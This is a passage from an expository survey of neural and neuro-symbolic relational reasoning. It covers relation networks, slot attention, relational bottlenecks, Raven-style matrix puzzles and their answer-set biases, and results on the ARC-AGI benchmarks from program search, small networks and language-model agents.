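where $o_1, o_2, \dots$ are vectors for the objects, and $f$ and $g$ are small networks that learn during training. Suppose a picture contains six shapes, and the question is how many others have the same shape as the green one. Then $g$ could output 1 when its first object is green and its second is a different object of the same shape, and 0 for every other pair. The sum is the answer, and $f$ only has to pass it on. An ordinary network that received all six objects at once would have to learn the comparison separately for each of the 36 ordered pairs.

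On drawings of this kind, a convolutional network followed by a relation network got more than 94% of the relational questions right. A version with an ordinary network in place of the relation network got only 63%, although it had more weights and did just as well on questions about single objects. When asked for the shape of the nearest or furthest object, this version got 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible shapes.

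Santoro and colleagues also tested the relation network on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with questions such as whether any rubber thing is the same size as the yellow cylinder. It got 95.5% right, compared with 92.6% for people and 68.5% for the best earlier model that had only the pictures and questions. The earlier model reached 76.6% when the researchers retrained it, so not all of the gain came from comparing pairs.

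The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of objects, so 100 objects need 10,000. The "objects" were just the cells of a grid laid over the image, and a cell might contain half a cube or a piece of background. A more basic weakness is that $g$ does not have to compare the two objects. It receives both in full and can respond to the colour of one and ignore the other. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, a review of such designs, give this as the reason relation networks can still learn shortcuts.

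### Passing messages along edges

Often only some things affect each other. A graph network takes the objects as nodes and computes relations only where there is an edge. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) uses the example of rubber balls joined by springs. Leaving out gravity and other properties of the whole system, one update has two steps:

$$e'_k=\phi_e(e_k,v_r,v_s),\qquad v'_i=\phi_v\Big(\sum_{k\to i} e'_k,\; v_i\Big)$$

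First, $\phi_e$ computes a message for each edge $k$ from the spring $e_k$ and the two balls it joins, $v_r$ and $v_s$. Then $\phi_v$ computes each ball's new state from its old state and the sum of the messages that reach it.

Suppose balls A, B and C lie on a line at positions 0, 3 and 4, joined by springs A–B and B–C, each with natural length 2 and strength 1. The first spring is stretched by 1 and pulls B to the left with force 1. The second is compressed by 1 and pushes B to the left, also with force 1. The messages sum to 2, so if B has mass 2 and starts at rest, it moves left at speed 0.1 after 0.1 seconds. C has no spring to A, so it can affect A only in the second round of messages, through B. In a graph network, $\phi_e$ and $\phi_v$ are learned, and because every spring uses the same $\phi_e$, the network can process any number of balls.

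Someone has to choose the graph's edges, and a wrong graph can ruin the result. Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *From Priors to Predictions*, tested graph networks on 75 puzzles in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another. Each network trained on only two to six examples of its puzzle. When every tile was a node with edges to its eight neighbours, the networks solved 9 of the 75, all of which had local rules such as shifting or reflecting a shape. In one of the unsolved puzzles, every region of fewer than three tiles must be recoloured green. A graph network could learn that rule from a few examples if each node was a whole region labelled with its size, but whoever draws that graph has already done much of the reasoning by grouping the tiles into regions and counting them.

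Jia, Pan and Ji (2026), in *Neural Structural Reasoner*, wire facts into the network. It has units for each person, each relation, and combinations such as "Colin" with "father of". A query activates "Colin" and "father of", and the activity travels along a connection to the answer. For 1,000 people and 10 relations, the design needs up to 20,000 combination units, because it also stores each relation in reverse. It fills in missing facts by learning, for example, that "father of" twice in a row amounts to "grandfather of". Its accuracy was competitive with methods that store facts as vectors, though not the best on every test, and it trained faster than several of them. However, the facts it takes as input are already in the form of two things and a relation.

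### Finding the objects

A network that compares objects needs a way to find them. Slot attention, from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, divides an image among a fixed number of vectors, called slots, without labels that mark the objects. The slots start at random values and then compete for each location in the image. If $k_i$ is the key of location $i$ and $q_j$ the query of slot $j$, the weight is

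$$a_{i,j}=\frac{e^{k_i\cdot q_j/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_l e^{k_i\cdot q_l/\sqrt{D}}}$$

where $D$ is the length of the vectors. The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, whereas in an ordinary attention head it runs over the locations. If a patch of a red cube fits one slot with a score of 2 and another with a score of 0, the first slot gets 88% of the patch and the second gets 12%. With ordinary attention, both slots could concentrate on the cube and ignore the ball beside it. Each slot then updates itself with the average of what it has won, and after three rounds the slots have usually settled on different objects.

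Locatello and colleagues trained the slots by having each one reconstruct its part of the picture, then scored how well the resulting division matched the true objects, ignoring the background. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, slot attention scored 98.8% on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects and 91.3% on images of overlapping flat shapes. An ordinary network in its place scored about 60% on both.

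These are artificial scenes with clean edges. According to *QASA* (2026), later versions work better on photographs when the slots have to reproduce a pretrained network's features instead of the pixels. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, still find that slots are too sensitive to low-level detail and contain too little information about what the objects are.

### Letting only the relations through

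Slots carry features such as colour and shape, and a network that receives them can still learn shortcuts. A stricter design discards the features and passes on only the results of comparisons. Webb, Frankland and colleagues call this a relational bottleneck. In its simplest form, the network multiplies the vectors of every two items and keeps only the table of results. If different items have vectors at right angles and all have length one, the patterns ABA and ABB become

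$$
\text{ABA}:\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad
\text{ABB}:\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

"Dog cat dog" and "plane car plane" have the same table, so whatever later layers learn from dogs and cats also applies to planes and cars.

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, get the same effect with a memory. One part of their network turns each image into a vector. Another part, the controller, produces the answer but never receives those vectors. The memory stores each vector with a label that the controller generates. When a new image arrives, the memory compares its vector with the stored ones and returns their labels to the controller, weighted by how well the vectors match. A second dog after "dog cat" and a second plane after "plane car" therefore both bring back mainly the first label.

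The memory must also return a score for how good the match was. In a same-different test with two images, it holds only one vector when the second image arrives. Because the weights always add up to one, that vector gets all the weight, so without the score the controller would receive the same label whether or not the images matched. Removing the score hurt performance on same-different problems but not on ABA patterns, where finding the best match is enough.

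The tests used pictures of 100 characters. After training on only five of them, the network got at least 95% right on problems using the other 95, in tests of sameness, sameness between pairs, ABA-type patterns and sets of three. Two characters and four training problems were enough for it to learn same-different. Six other networks, including a transformer, failed the hardest versions. The relation network did badly on ABA patterns even when it had seen all the characters, probably because it compares two things at a time and the pattern involves three. It did much better with 100,000 training problems than with 10,000.

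The memory explains only part of the generalisation, because every network in the comparison also rescaled its vectors relative to the other images in the same problem, and all of them generalised much worse without this step. Each image also contained a single character on a plain background, so the networks did not have to separate objects.

### The Abstractor

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, built the bottleneck into a transformer. The values that an ordinary attention head copies carry the features of the things compared. In the Abstractor, the head copies learned vectors called symbols instead:

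$$\text{ordinary head: }\sum_j a_{i,j}\,v_j\qquad\qquad \text{Abstractor: }\sum_j a_{i,j}\,s_j$$

In the simplest version, the symbol $s_j$ belongs to position $j$ and stays the same whatever word appears there, so "lamp fork lamp" and "moss kite moss" give the same output. Some attention heads in Llama 3 seem to do something similar, although nobody designed them to.

The Abstractor can also represent relations with a direction. The tables above cannot record that A is larger than B, because the entry for A and B always equals the entry for B and A. The Abstractor avoids this by encoding an item differently as a query and as a key. Altabaa and colleagues tested this with 64 random vectors in an arbitrary order. They trained networks on up to half of the 4,096 ordered pairs and tested them on other pairs of the same vectors. The Abstractor learned the order, but a network with a symmetric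 table could not learn it.

On a harder task, sorting ten items, the Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a transformer of similar size. Practicing first on a related sorting task, in which one part of the order was different, helped the Abstractor learn faster but did not help the transformer.

Altabaa and colleagues also compared the Abstractor with a network that received the relations directly. In the card game SET, three cards form a set if their colours are all the same or all different, and likewise for number, pattern and shape. To decide this, it is enough to know whether each of the three pairs of cards matches on each of the four attributes, which makes twelve yes/no facts. If exactly one pair has the same colour, for example, the cards are not a set. A network that received these twelve facts needed only somewhat fewer examples than an Abstractor that received pictures. But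 the Abstractor had a head start, because the researchers had first trained it to judge sameness on each attribute separately.

### A matrix puzzle

Psychologists use Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s, to measure how well people find relations in unfamiliar material. A puzzle consists of a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver usually chooses among eight candidates. Here is a puzzle in words, in which a higher number means a darker shade:

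| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Small triangle, shade 1 | Small square, shade 2 | Small circle, shade 3 |
| Row 2 | Large square, shade 2 | Large circle, shade 3 | Large triangle, shade 5 |
| Row 3 | Medium circle, shade 1 | Medium triangle, shade 3 | ? |

The puzzle's rules can be found only by comparing pictures. Each row contains a triangle, a square and a circle, so the missing shape is a square. Size is constant within a row, so the square is medium. In rows 1 and 2, the third shade is the sum of the first two, so the answer is a medium square of shade 4. Row 1 also fits a rule that each picture is one shade darker than the last, but row 2 does not.

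### New puzzles, familiar and unfamiliar

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, generated 1.2 million training puzzles for each of eight tests. Their best model turned each picture into one vector and used a relation network to score the grid with each candidate in place. It got 62.6% right on new puzzles like those in training. ResNet-50, a standard image network, got 42.0%, and a version of it that received only the eight candidates got 22.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

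The other tests held something back. In a second experiment, the model also had to name the rules, objects and attributes involved.

| What the test puzzles contained | Answer only (%) | Answer and explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same mixture as in training | 62.6 | 76.9 |
| Shades and sizes between those in training | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| New pairings of familiar rules | 41.9 | 56.3 |
| A new combination of rule, object and attribute | 19.0 | 20.1 |
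| Rules about the colour of shapes, never seen in training | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Shades and sizes beyond those in training | 17.2 | 15.5 |

The model could recombine rules it knew, and practice in explaining its answers helped. But it could not apply a rule to the colour of shapes after learning it for the colour of lines. Barrett and colleagues think a person would almost certainly manage this, although they did not test people formally. They suggest the failure in the last row may be perceptual, because the model had never processed such dark or large shapes.

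Later networks improved mainly on puzzles similar to those in their training data. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) lists one that scored 98.0% on the ordinary test but 14.9% on puzzles with shades and sizes outside the training range. Of the 32 methods it compares, only 9 had results for all eight tests.

### Answers without the puzzle

RAVEN, a smaller collection of matrix puzzles from 2019, had a flaw in its candidates. The generator made wrong answers by altering the right one, so the right answer tended to share the most attributes with the others. In the puzzle above, the candidates might include:

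- medium square, shade 4
- large square, shade 4
- medium circle, shade 4
- medium square, shade 5

The most common size is medium, the most common shape is a square, and the most common shade is 4. A solver can use these values to pick the right answer without looking at the grid.

Networks can do well on RAVEN without seeing the matrix. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that three networks given only the candidate answers scored between 71.9% and 94.2%, while people score 84.4%. I-RAVEN, a repaired version, generates the eight candidates by repeatedly splitting them into halves that differ in one attribute, so no value is more common than its alternative. The same three networks scored 12.2% to 14.2% on it. CoPINet, which compares the candidates with one another, fell from 91.4% to 46.1% even when given the whole puzzle. RAVEN-FAIR, another repaired version, keeps some of the bias, since a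 network given only the candidates still scored 17.2%.

The Scattering Compositional Learner, which has no explicit rules and only about 137,000 weights, still got 95.0% of I-RAVEN puzzles right. It splits its vectors into groups and applies the same small network to each, much as a relation network reuses one computation. But on Barrett and colleagues' puzzles, a version of it scored 12.7% on rules about the colour of shapes and 17.3% on values beyond the training range.

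### Explicit reasoning over learned perception

A hybrid system uses a neural network for perception and explicit rules for reasoning. In 2017, one such system learned to translate CLEVR questions into small programs and answered 96.9% of them correctly, slightly more than the relation network. But it needed correct programs to learn from, and without them the relation network was far more accurate. The neuro-symbolic concept learner, which Jiayuan Mao and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns from pictures, questions and answers alone. It represents each object as a vector and turns a question into steps such as "find the red things, find the things to the left of them, count". People supplied the list of possible steps, but the system learned what "red" looks like and how to translate questions into steps.

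For matrix puzzles, Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe a hybrid called PrAE. Its neural part outputs probabilities for each attribute, and its symbolic part uses them to judge the rules. Suppose the first shade in a row is certainly 1, the second is 2 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2, and the third is 3 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. The rule "the third is the sum of the first two" then holds with probability

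$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$$

The system does this for every rule and attribute, and uses the likeliest rules to generate the missing picture.

Checking every combination of values is slow. In 2023 Michael Hersche and colleagues published a neuro-vector-symbolic architecture, which does the same reasoning with long vectors that resemble compressed tensor products. A number can be represented as a list of rotations. If one entry of the vector for 1 is a turn of 40 degrees, the same entry for 3 is a turn of 120 degrees. Combining them gives 160 degrees, which is the entry for 4, so one operation on vectors adds the numbers. The reasoning was about a hundred times faster than the symbolic equivalent, and the system got 87.7% right on RAVEN and 88.1% on I-RAVEN. The similar scores suggest that it did not use the shortcut. The Scattering Compositional Learner was more accurate on I-RAVEN,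 so explicit rules were not necessary for familiar kinds of puzzle.

### Against large reasoning models

Explicit rules helped more when the puzzles changed. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), by Giacomo Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, compared a hybrid called ARLC with two language models that reason step by step. The models received the puzzles as text rather than images. The harder version had longer rows and a wider range of values. The researchers also imitated unreliable vision by adding irrelevant attributes that varied at random and giving the values as probabilities instead of certainties.

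| System | I-RAVEN (%) | Harder version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARLC | 98.6 | 88.0 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 86.6 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6 | 23.2 |

The language models' scores fell almost to chance, although o3-mini wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning on the harder puzzles. This is good evidence that a system with built-in probabilistic rules handles unreliable input better than these two models did, but weak evidence about language models in general. Both models date from January 2025, and newer models have since solved nearly all the shuffled-alphabet puzzles that GPT-4 often got wrong. The comparison also favours ARLC, which was built for matrix puzzles, while the language models had to work out from the prompt how to treat the probabilities.

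### What built-in relations buy

The clearest benefit is learning from fewer examples. A network that receives only relations has fewer possible solutions to search through, and cannot arrive at one based on the colour of a particular object. Children learn to count out one object, then two, and so on up to about five, after which they quickly master larger numbers. In a study cited by Webb, Frankland and colleagues, a network with the external memory showed the same sudden improvement, whereas a transformer took about equally long to learn each number.

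The saving in data is guaranteed only on relational tasks, which Webb, Frankland and colleagues define as tasks where the relations alone contain all the information needed for the answer, so a bottleneck can't discard anything important. Most of the experiments favouring these designs used such tasks, which the designers chose. Ordinary networks can also develop symbol-like mechanisms on these tasks if the training data are varied enough, so the design seems to save data more than it adds an ability.

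Transfer is more limited than the results with new characters suggest. A network with a built-in way to compare vectors can handle a new item only if its encoder gives the item a usable vector. Barrett and colleagues' relation network compared pictures but failed on shades outside its training range.

A strict bottleneck makes a network less general. It cannot solve $5z+2=9$, for example, because the answer depends on the numbers themselves as well as on how they are related. So when Altabaa and colleagues trained an Abstractor on school mathematics, they added a second, ordinary path that let the features through. It learned faster than transformers on all five kinds of problem, including a transformer with about as many weights. But with this path, the design no longer guarantees that the answer depends only on relations.

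## Inferring a rule from a few examples: the ARC puzzles

Matrix puzzles reuse a small set of rules, so a network can learn them in training and then only has to recognise which ones apply. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI), a collection in which every puzzle has its own rule. Chollet defines general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently and to solve problems that nobody designed or trained the system to solve. ARC was his first attempt to measure it.

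*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and has at most two attempts to produce its output with every cell correct. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns and use ten colours. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only basic notions that children usually have by the age of four, such as that a scene contains separate objects and that they can be counted.

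### A small puzzle

Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than most real ones. An empty cell is 0, a grey cell is 5 and a red cell is 2. These are the two examples:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}5&5&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\5&5&5&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}5&5&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\2&2&2&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}5&5&5&0\\0&0&0&0\\5&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}2&2&2&0\\0&0&0&0\\5&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

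And this is the test input:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}5&5&5&5\\0&0&0&0\\5&5&5&0\end{pmatrix}\to\ ?
$$

The first example alone fits the rule "the bottom bar turns red", but the second does not. Most people would probably say that the longest bar turns red, and colour the top row of the test grid. However, the rule "a bar of three cells turns red" also fits both examples, and it colours the bottom row instead. Being the longest is a relation between bars, whereas having three cells is a feature of one bar. A third example in which the longest bar had two cells and turned red would rule out the three-cell rule.

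A solver can answer in two ways. It can predict the output grid directly, or it can write a program that turns inputs into outputs and then run it on the test grid. This Python program works for the puzzle above:

```
def solve(grid):
    target = max(row.count(5) for row in grid)
    return [[2 if cell == 5 and row.count(5) == target else cell
             for cell in row] for row in grid]
```

The second line finds the length of the longest bar, and the rest turns the grey cells red in every row with that many of them. An advantage of writing a program is that the solver can run it on the examples and discard it if it gets one wrong. But a wrong program can also pass this check. If the second line were `target = 3`, the program would reproduce both examples but fail on the test grid.

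### Three versions and three sets of puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format. According to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, the designers removed all puzzles that a brute-force search could solve, and most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second in May 2025, and treats anything under 5% as noise. The average person gets 76% on the first version and 60% on the second, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). At least two people solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2.

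ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to act to get any examples.

Scores for ARC-AGI-2 come from three sets of 120 puzzles and are not strictly comparable across sets. Anyone can download the public evaluation set. The semi-private set is unpublished, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has sent its puzzles to commercial models, so some may have leaked. The foundation has never shared the private set. In its yearly competition, entries run offline on four modest graphics processors (GPUs) for at most twelve hours. The leaderboard during the competition uses the semi-private set, and the final ranking uses the private one.

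### Searching for programs without a network

In 2026, Case and Danger built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. It searches for a program that compresses the puzzle's examples, meaning a short program that leaves few errors to correct. The evolutionary search repeatedly varies the better programs and keeps the improvements. Pattern matchers for basic notions such as movement, counting and sameness guide the search.

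AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set, the equivalent of 16 puzzles out of 120. It used 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which cost 0.0035 cents. The score is close to that of the third-placed entry in the 2025 competition (12.64%), although that entry was scored on private puzzles.

A preference for short programs does not always lead to the intended rule. In Python, `target = 3` is much shorter than the line that finds the longest bar. In a language with a command for "longest", the two would be about equally long. Simplicity therefore depends on the vocabulary people give the search, just as the relations in SME's input lists determined which analogies it could find.

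Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition. The combination scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, and they conclude that neural and symbolic methods do better together than either alone. The evidence for this is thin. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, ran NVARC's released model four times on the semi-private set and got an average of 28.96%. Repeated runs of one set-up varied by about two points, and their improved version averaged 33.06% with no symbolic part.

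### Small networks trained on the puzzles themselves

Some researchers train tiny networks from random weights, with no text from the internet, and Chollet and colleagues describe two. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights. It guesses the output grid, then improves the guess up to 16 times with the same network. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights and trains on one puzzle at a time, for about 20 minutes on a single GPU. Like AlexNot, it looks for a short description of the puzzle, but by adjusting weights instead of searching through programs. It scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

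In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer for an hour and a half on one GPU. The network learns a separate vector for each puzzle, and its training data includes the examples from the test puzzles but not the puzzles' answers. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

These results show that a network can infer some rules without training on a large part of the internet. However, Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so the network mainly has to recombine concepts from training. The much lower scores on ARC-AGI-2, where puzzles combine several rules, suggest that recombining is the hard part. By December 2026, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

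### Language models: grids, reasoning and programs

Nguyen and Trinh tested three open language models on the semi-private puzzles, all under the competition's limits. The first was NVARC's model, which has 4 billion weights and writes the output grid directly. It solves a puzzle in four steps:

1. It trains briefly on the puzzle's own examples, in many rotated, reflected and recoloured versions.
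2. It reads the test input in 16 such versions and lists every output grid that it considers likely enough.
3. It turns these candidates back to the original orientation and rates how likely each one is in eight fresh versions.
4. It submits the two best.

Rotating a puzzle or changing its colours usually leaves the rule intact, so the network should rate the right answer as likely in every version. A method that uses this idea, along with training on each puzzle and a search for answers, averaged 33.06% after extra training on real ARC puzzles. Without the training on each puzzle or the search, a larger model that picked two of the candidate grids scored 10.42%. The method thus depends heavily on learning from each puzzle. Any rule the network learns is stored in its weights, in a form that people can't read.

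The second model, Qwen3.8-27B, depends on reasoning in words before it answers. It scored 1.5% with reasoning switched off, 2.08% after Nguyen and Trinh trained it to write the grid immediately, and 26.81% with long reasoning. In a test on public puzzles, about half of its attempts reached the length limit, and only 14 of those 168 answers were right. Nguyen and Trinh then trained it on its own successful reasoning, used the twelve hours more carefully, and had it write a Python program after each answer and check the program on the examples. The score rose to 44.03%.

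The third model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 56.67% when given a tool for checking programs. Because the three models differ in size and training, the scores do not isolate the effect of writing programs.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, got much better results from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs for a puzzle, and another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the hardware and trained it further on recorded attempts. The best entry scored 87.22 on the leaderboard, with the same GPUs and time limit as Nguyen and Trinh. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

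On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced the final results on the private set. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

| System | Puzzles | Limit | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, direct prediction, 2025 | Private | Competition rules, 20 cents a puzzle | 24.03 |
| AlexNot, program search, 2026 | Public | 0.0035 cents a puzzle | 13.33 |
| Nguyen and Trinh, direct prediction, November 2026 | Semi-private | Four GPUs, 12 hours | 33.06 |
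| Nguyen and Trinh, reasoning with program checks, November 2026 | Semi-private | Four GPUs, 12 hours | 56.67 |
| Frieder, agents that write programs, December 2026 | Semi-private | Four GPUs, 12 hours | 87.22 |
| Yi-Chia Chen, December 2026 | Private | Competition rules | 91.25 |

### Rules learned in advance

Part of this rise may come from the models' familiarity with ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues think that commercial models have been trained on ARC data, by accident or on purpose. Their prompt to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. They cannot say how much this familiarity helps.

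Nguyen and Trinh's experiments with training data suggest that familiarity helps but does not give a model a general skill at inferring new rules. Training NVARC's model on 1,920 real puzzles raised its average score by almost three points. They also generated 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 different rules, but no model trained on these beat the one trained on real puzzles. In another experiment, they trained a network on 36,000 puzzles built mostly from 72 rules. Its accuracy on new puzzles with the same 72 rules rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but on real puzzles it went from 9 right answers out of 47 to 8.

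These findings are about a small model, and the private puzzles have rules that no public puzzle shares. Chen's 91.25% is therefore hard to explain by memory of particular puzzles, but long practice with similar puzzles could explain it.

### Games without instructions

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of possible actions. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people take when they first play. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as people do. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, note that the best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July.

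In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the test set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

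| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the gap does not come from what the model learned in training. More effort helped a lot without the adapter, perhaps because the model had to work out again what it had already found, but made almost no difference with it. Forgetting also uses up actions, since a player who forgets a result may test the same rule twice.

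The 99.9% score is therefore better evidence about whether the model can infer the rules of an unfamiliar game. The adapter makes the comparison with people fairer too, because people keep their memories between moves. The 62.7% score also depends on whether the model can tell which findings it will need later and write them down, which is a real but separate skill.

The pattern holds for other models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%.

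Some set-ups add much more than memory. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on the public games with a system that has lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 85.1% on the same games. Zeng and colleagues built a system that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the moves so far, and use it to plan. The system reached about 99% with two Claude models, but they replayed every game that scored below 80 with the second model and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games, so these scores are weaker evidence than scores on the semi-private ones.

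Giving a model extra information does not always help. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) gave a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next an automatic summary of the game at every turn. The model completed 41 to 43 levels in each of three runs with the summaries and 45 in each of two runs without them. The summaries left less space for the model's own record of the game.

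### Does the solver find the intended rule?

A solver can give the right answer without finding the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind, as the bars illustrate. To guard against this, Nguyen and Trinh kept an artificial puzzle only if the most similar rival rules failed on at least two of its six pairs and none of twelve shortcuts solved it. The shortcuts included always giving the same output and only swapping colours. Nguyen and Trinh also found that when a program reproduces all the examples of a real puzzle, its test answer is usually, but not always, right.

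Aioanei and colleagues looked for the same problem in ARC-AGI-3, where a model's reasoning shows what it takes the rules to be. In one game, the player must change a key until its shape, colour and orientation match a goal's. Stepping on a white plus sign rotates the key. In one recorded run, the model stepped on the plus, noticed a flash, and took the plus to be an item it had collected. In fact, the step had rotated the key to match the goal. Under either explanation the goal would now open, so reaching it could not show which was right. The model corrected itself nine calls later.

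People tested the rule more often than the model did. In 9 of 18 recorded human games, the player turned the key again before entering the goal, although this undid the match. The model did so in 1 of 4 games. Aioanei and colleagues suggest that people may have a drive to understand, but they accept that a player might go back for other reasons. The comparison also covers few games.

An incomplete rule led to mistakes on later levels. In all four of its published games, the model named the new colour-changing tile at the start of the third level, but in three of them it then walked to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven human players stepped on the colour tile first.

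Fine-tuning made the model check its rules far more often, but the model then completed fewer new levels in the same time. At points where a recorded game had gone wrong, telling the model the fact it had missed improved its next step, while general advice to check did not. The model could use the right relation when given it, as could the language models that found a relation in one word pair but failed to apply it to the next.

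These failures may be specific to weaker models. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be difficult if it had badly misunderstood the rules. This is indirect evidence, though, because a wrong rule can still lead to the right moves throughout a level.

### Are models that write programs hybrid systems?

For decades, Marcus has argued for hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbols, and he took the ARC-AGI-2 results of two 2025 language models, o3 and Grok 4, as support for this approach. A language model that writes and runs programs seems to be exactly such a hybrid. In the program for the bars, `row` is a variable that any row can fill, and the comparison works for bars of any length. The computer follows the program's rules exactly, which a network does not always do.

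The opposing view is that the network does the important part. For the bars, the hard step is seeing that relative length matters, not position or exact length, and the network does this when it writes the line with `max`. The computer would also run `target = 3`, and that line would pass the check on the examples. Someone who works out which sum to do and then uses a calculator has still done the reasoning. AlexNot, which had explicit programs, the same kind of check and hand-made guidance but no network to propose programs, solved about one public puzzle in eight.

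The evidence on how much the programs add is mixed. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system, built by the company Poetiq, in which a language model writes code for each puzzle, runs it, and fixes the errors. Chollet and colleagues confirmed that the system raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. But the cost rose from 81 cents to 31 dollars a puzzle, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts.

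The results for Nguyen and Trinh's second model suggest that programs play a smaller role. It scored 44.03% with program checks within the twelve-hour limit. The original model scored 42.4% when ARC Prize tested it without a time limit, using a prompt that asks for a grid. The program checks and the other changes mainly made up for the time limit.

A language model can also write symbols that are not run as code. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules in its reasoning and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. This supports Marcus's view that explicit symbols are useful for inferring rules. It does not support the stronger view that people have to build the symbols in, because nobody gave the model this shorthand. The model probably learned to write such notation from human-written code and mathematics in its training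 data.
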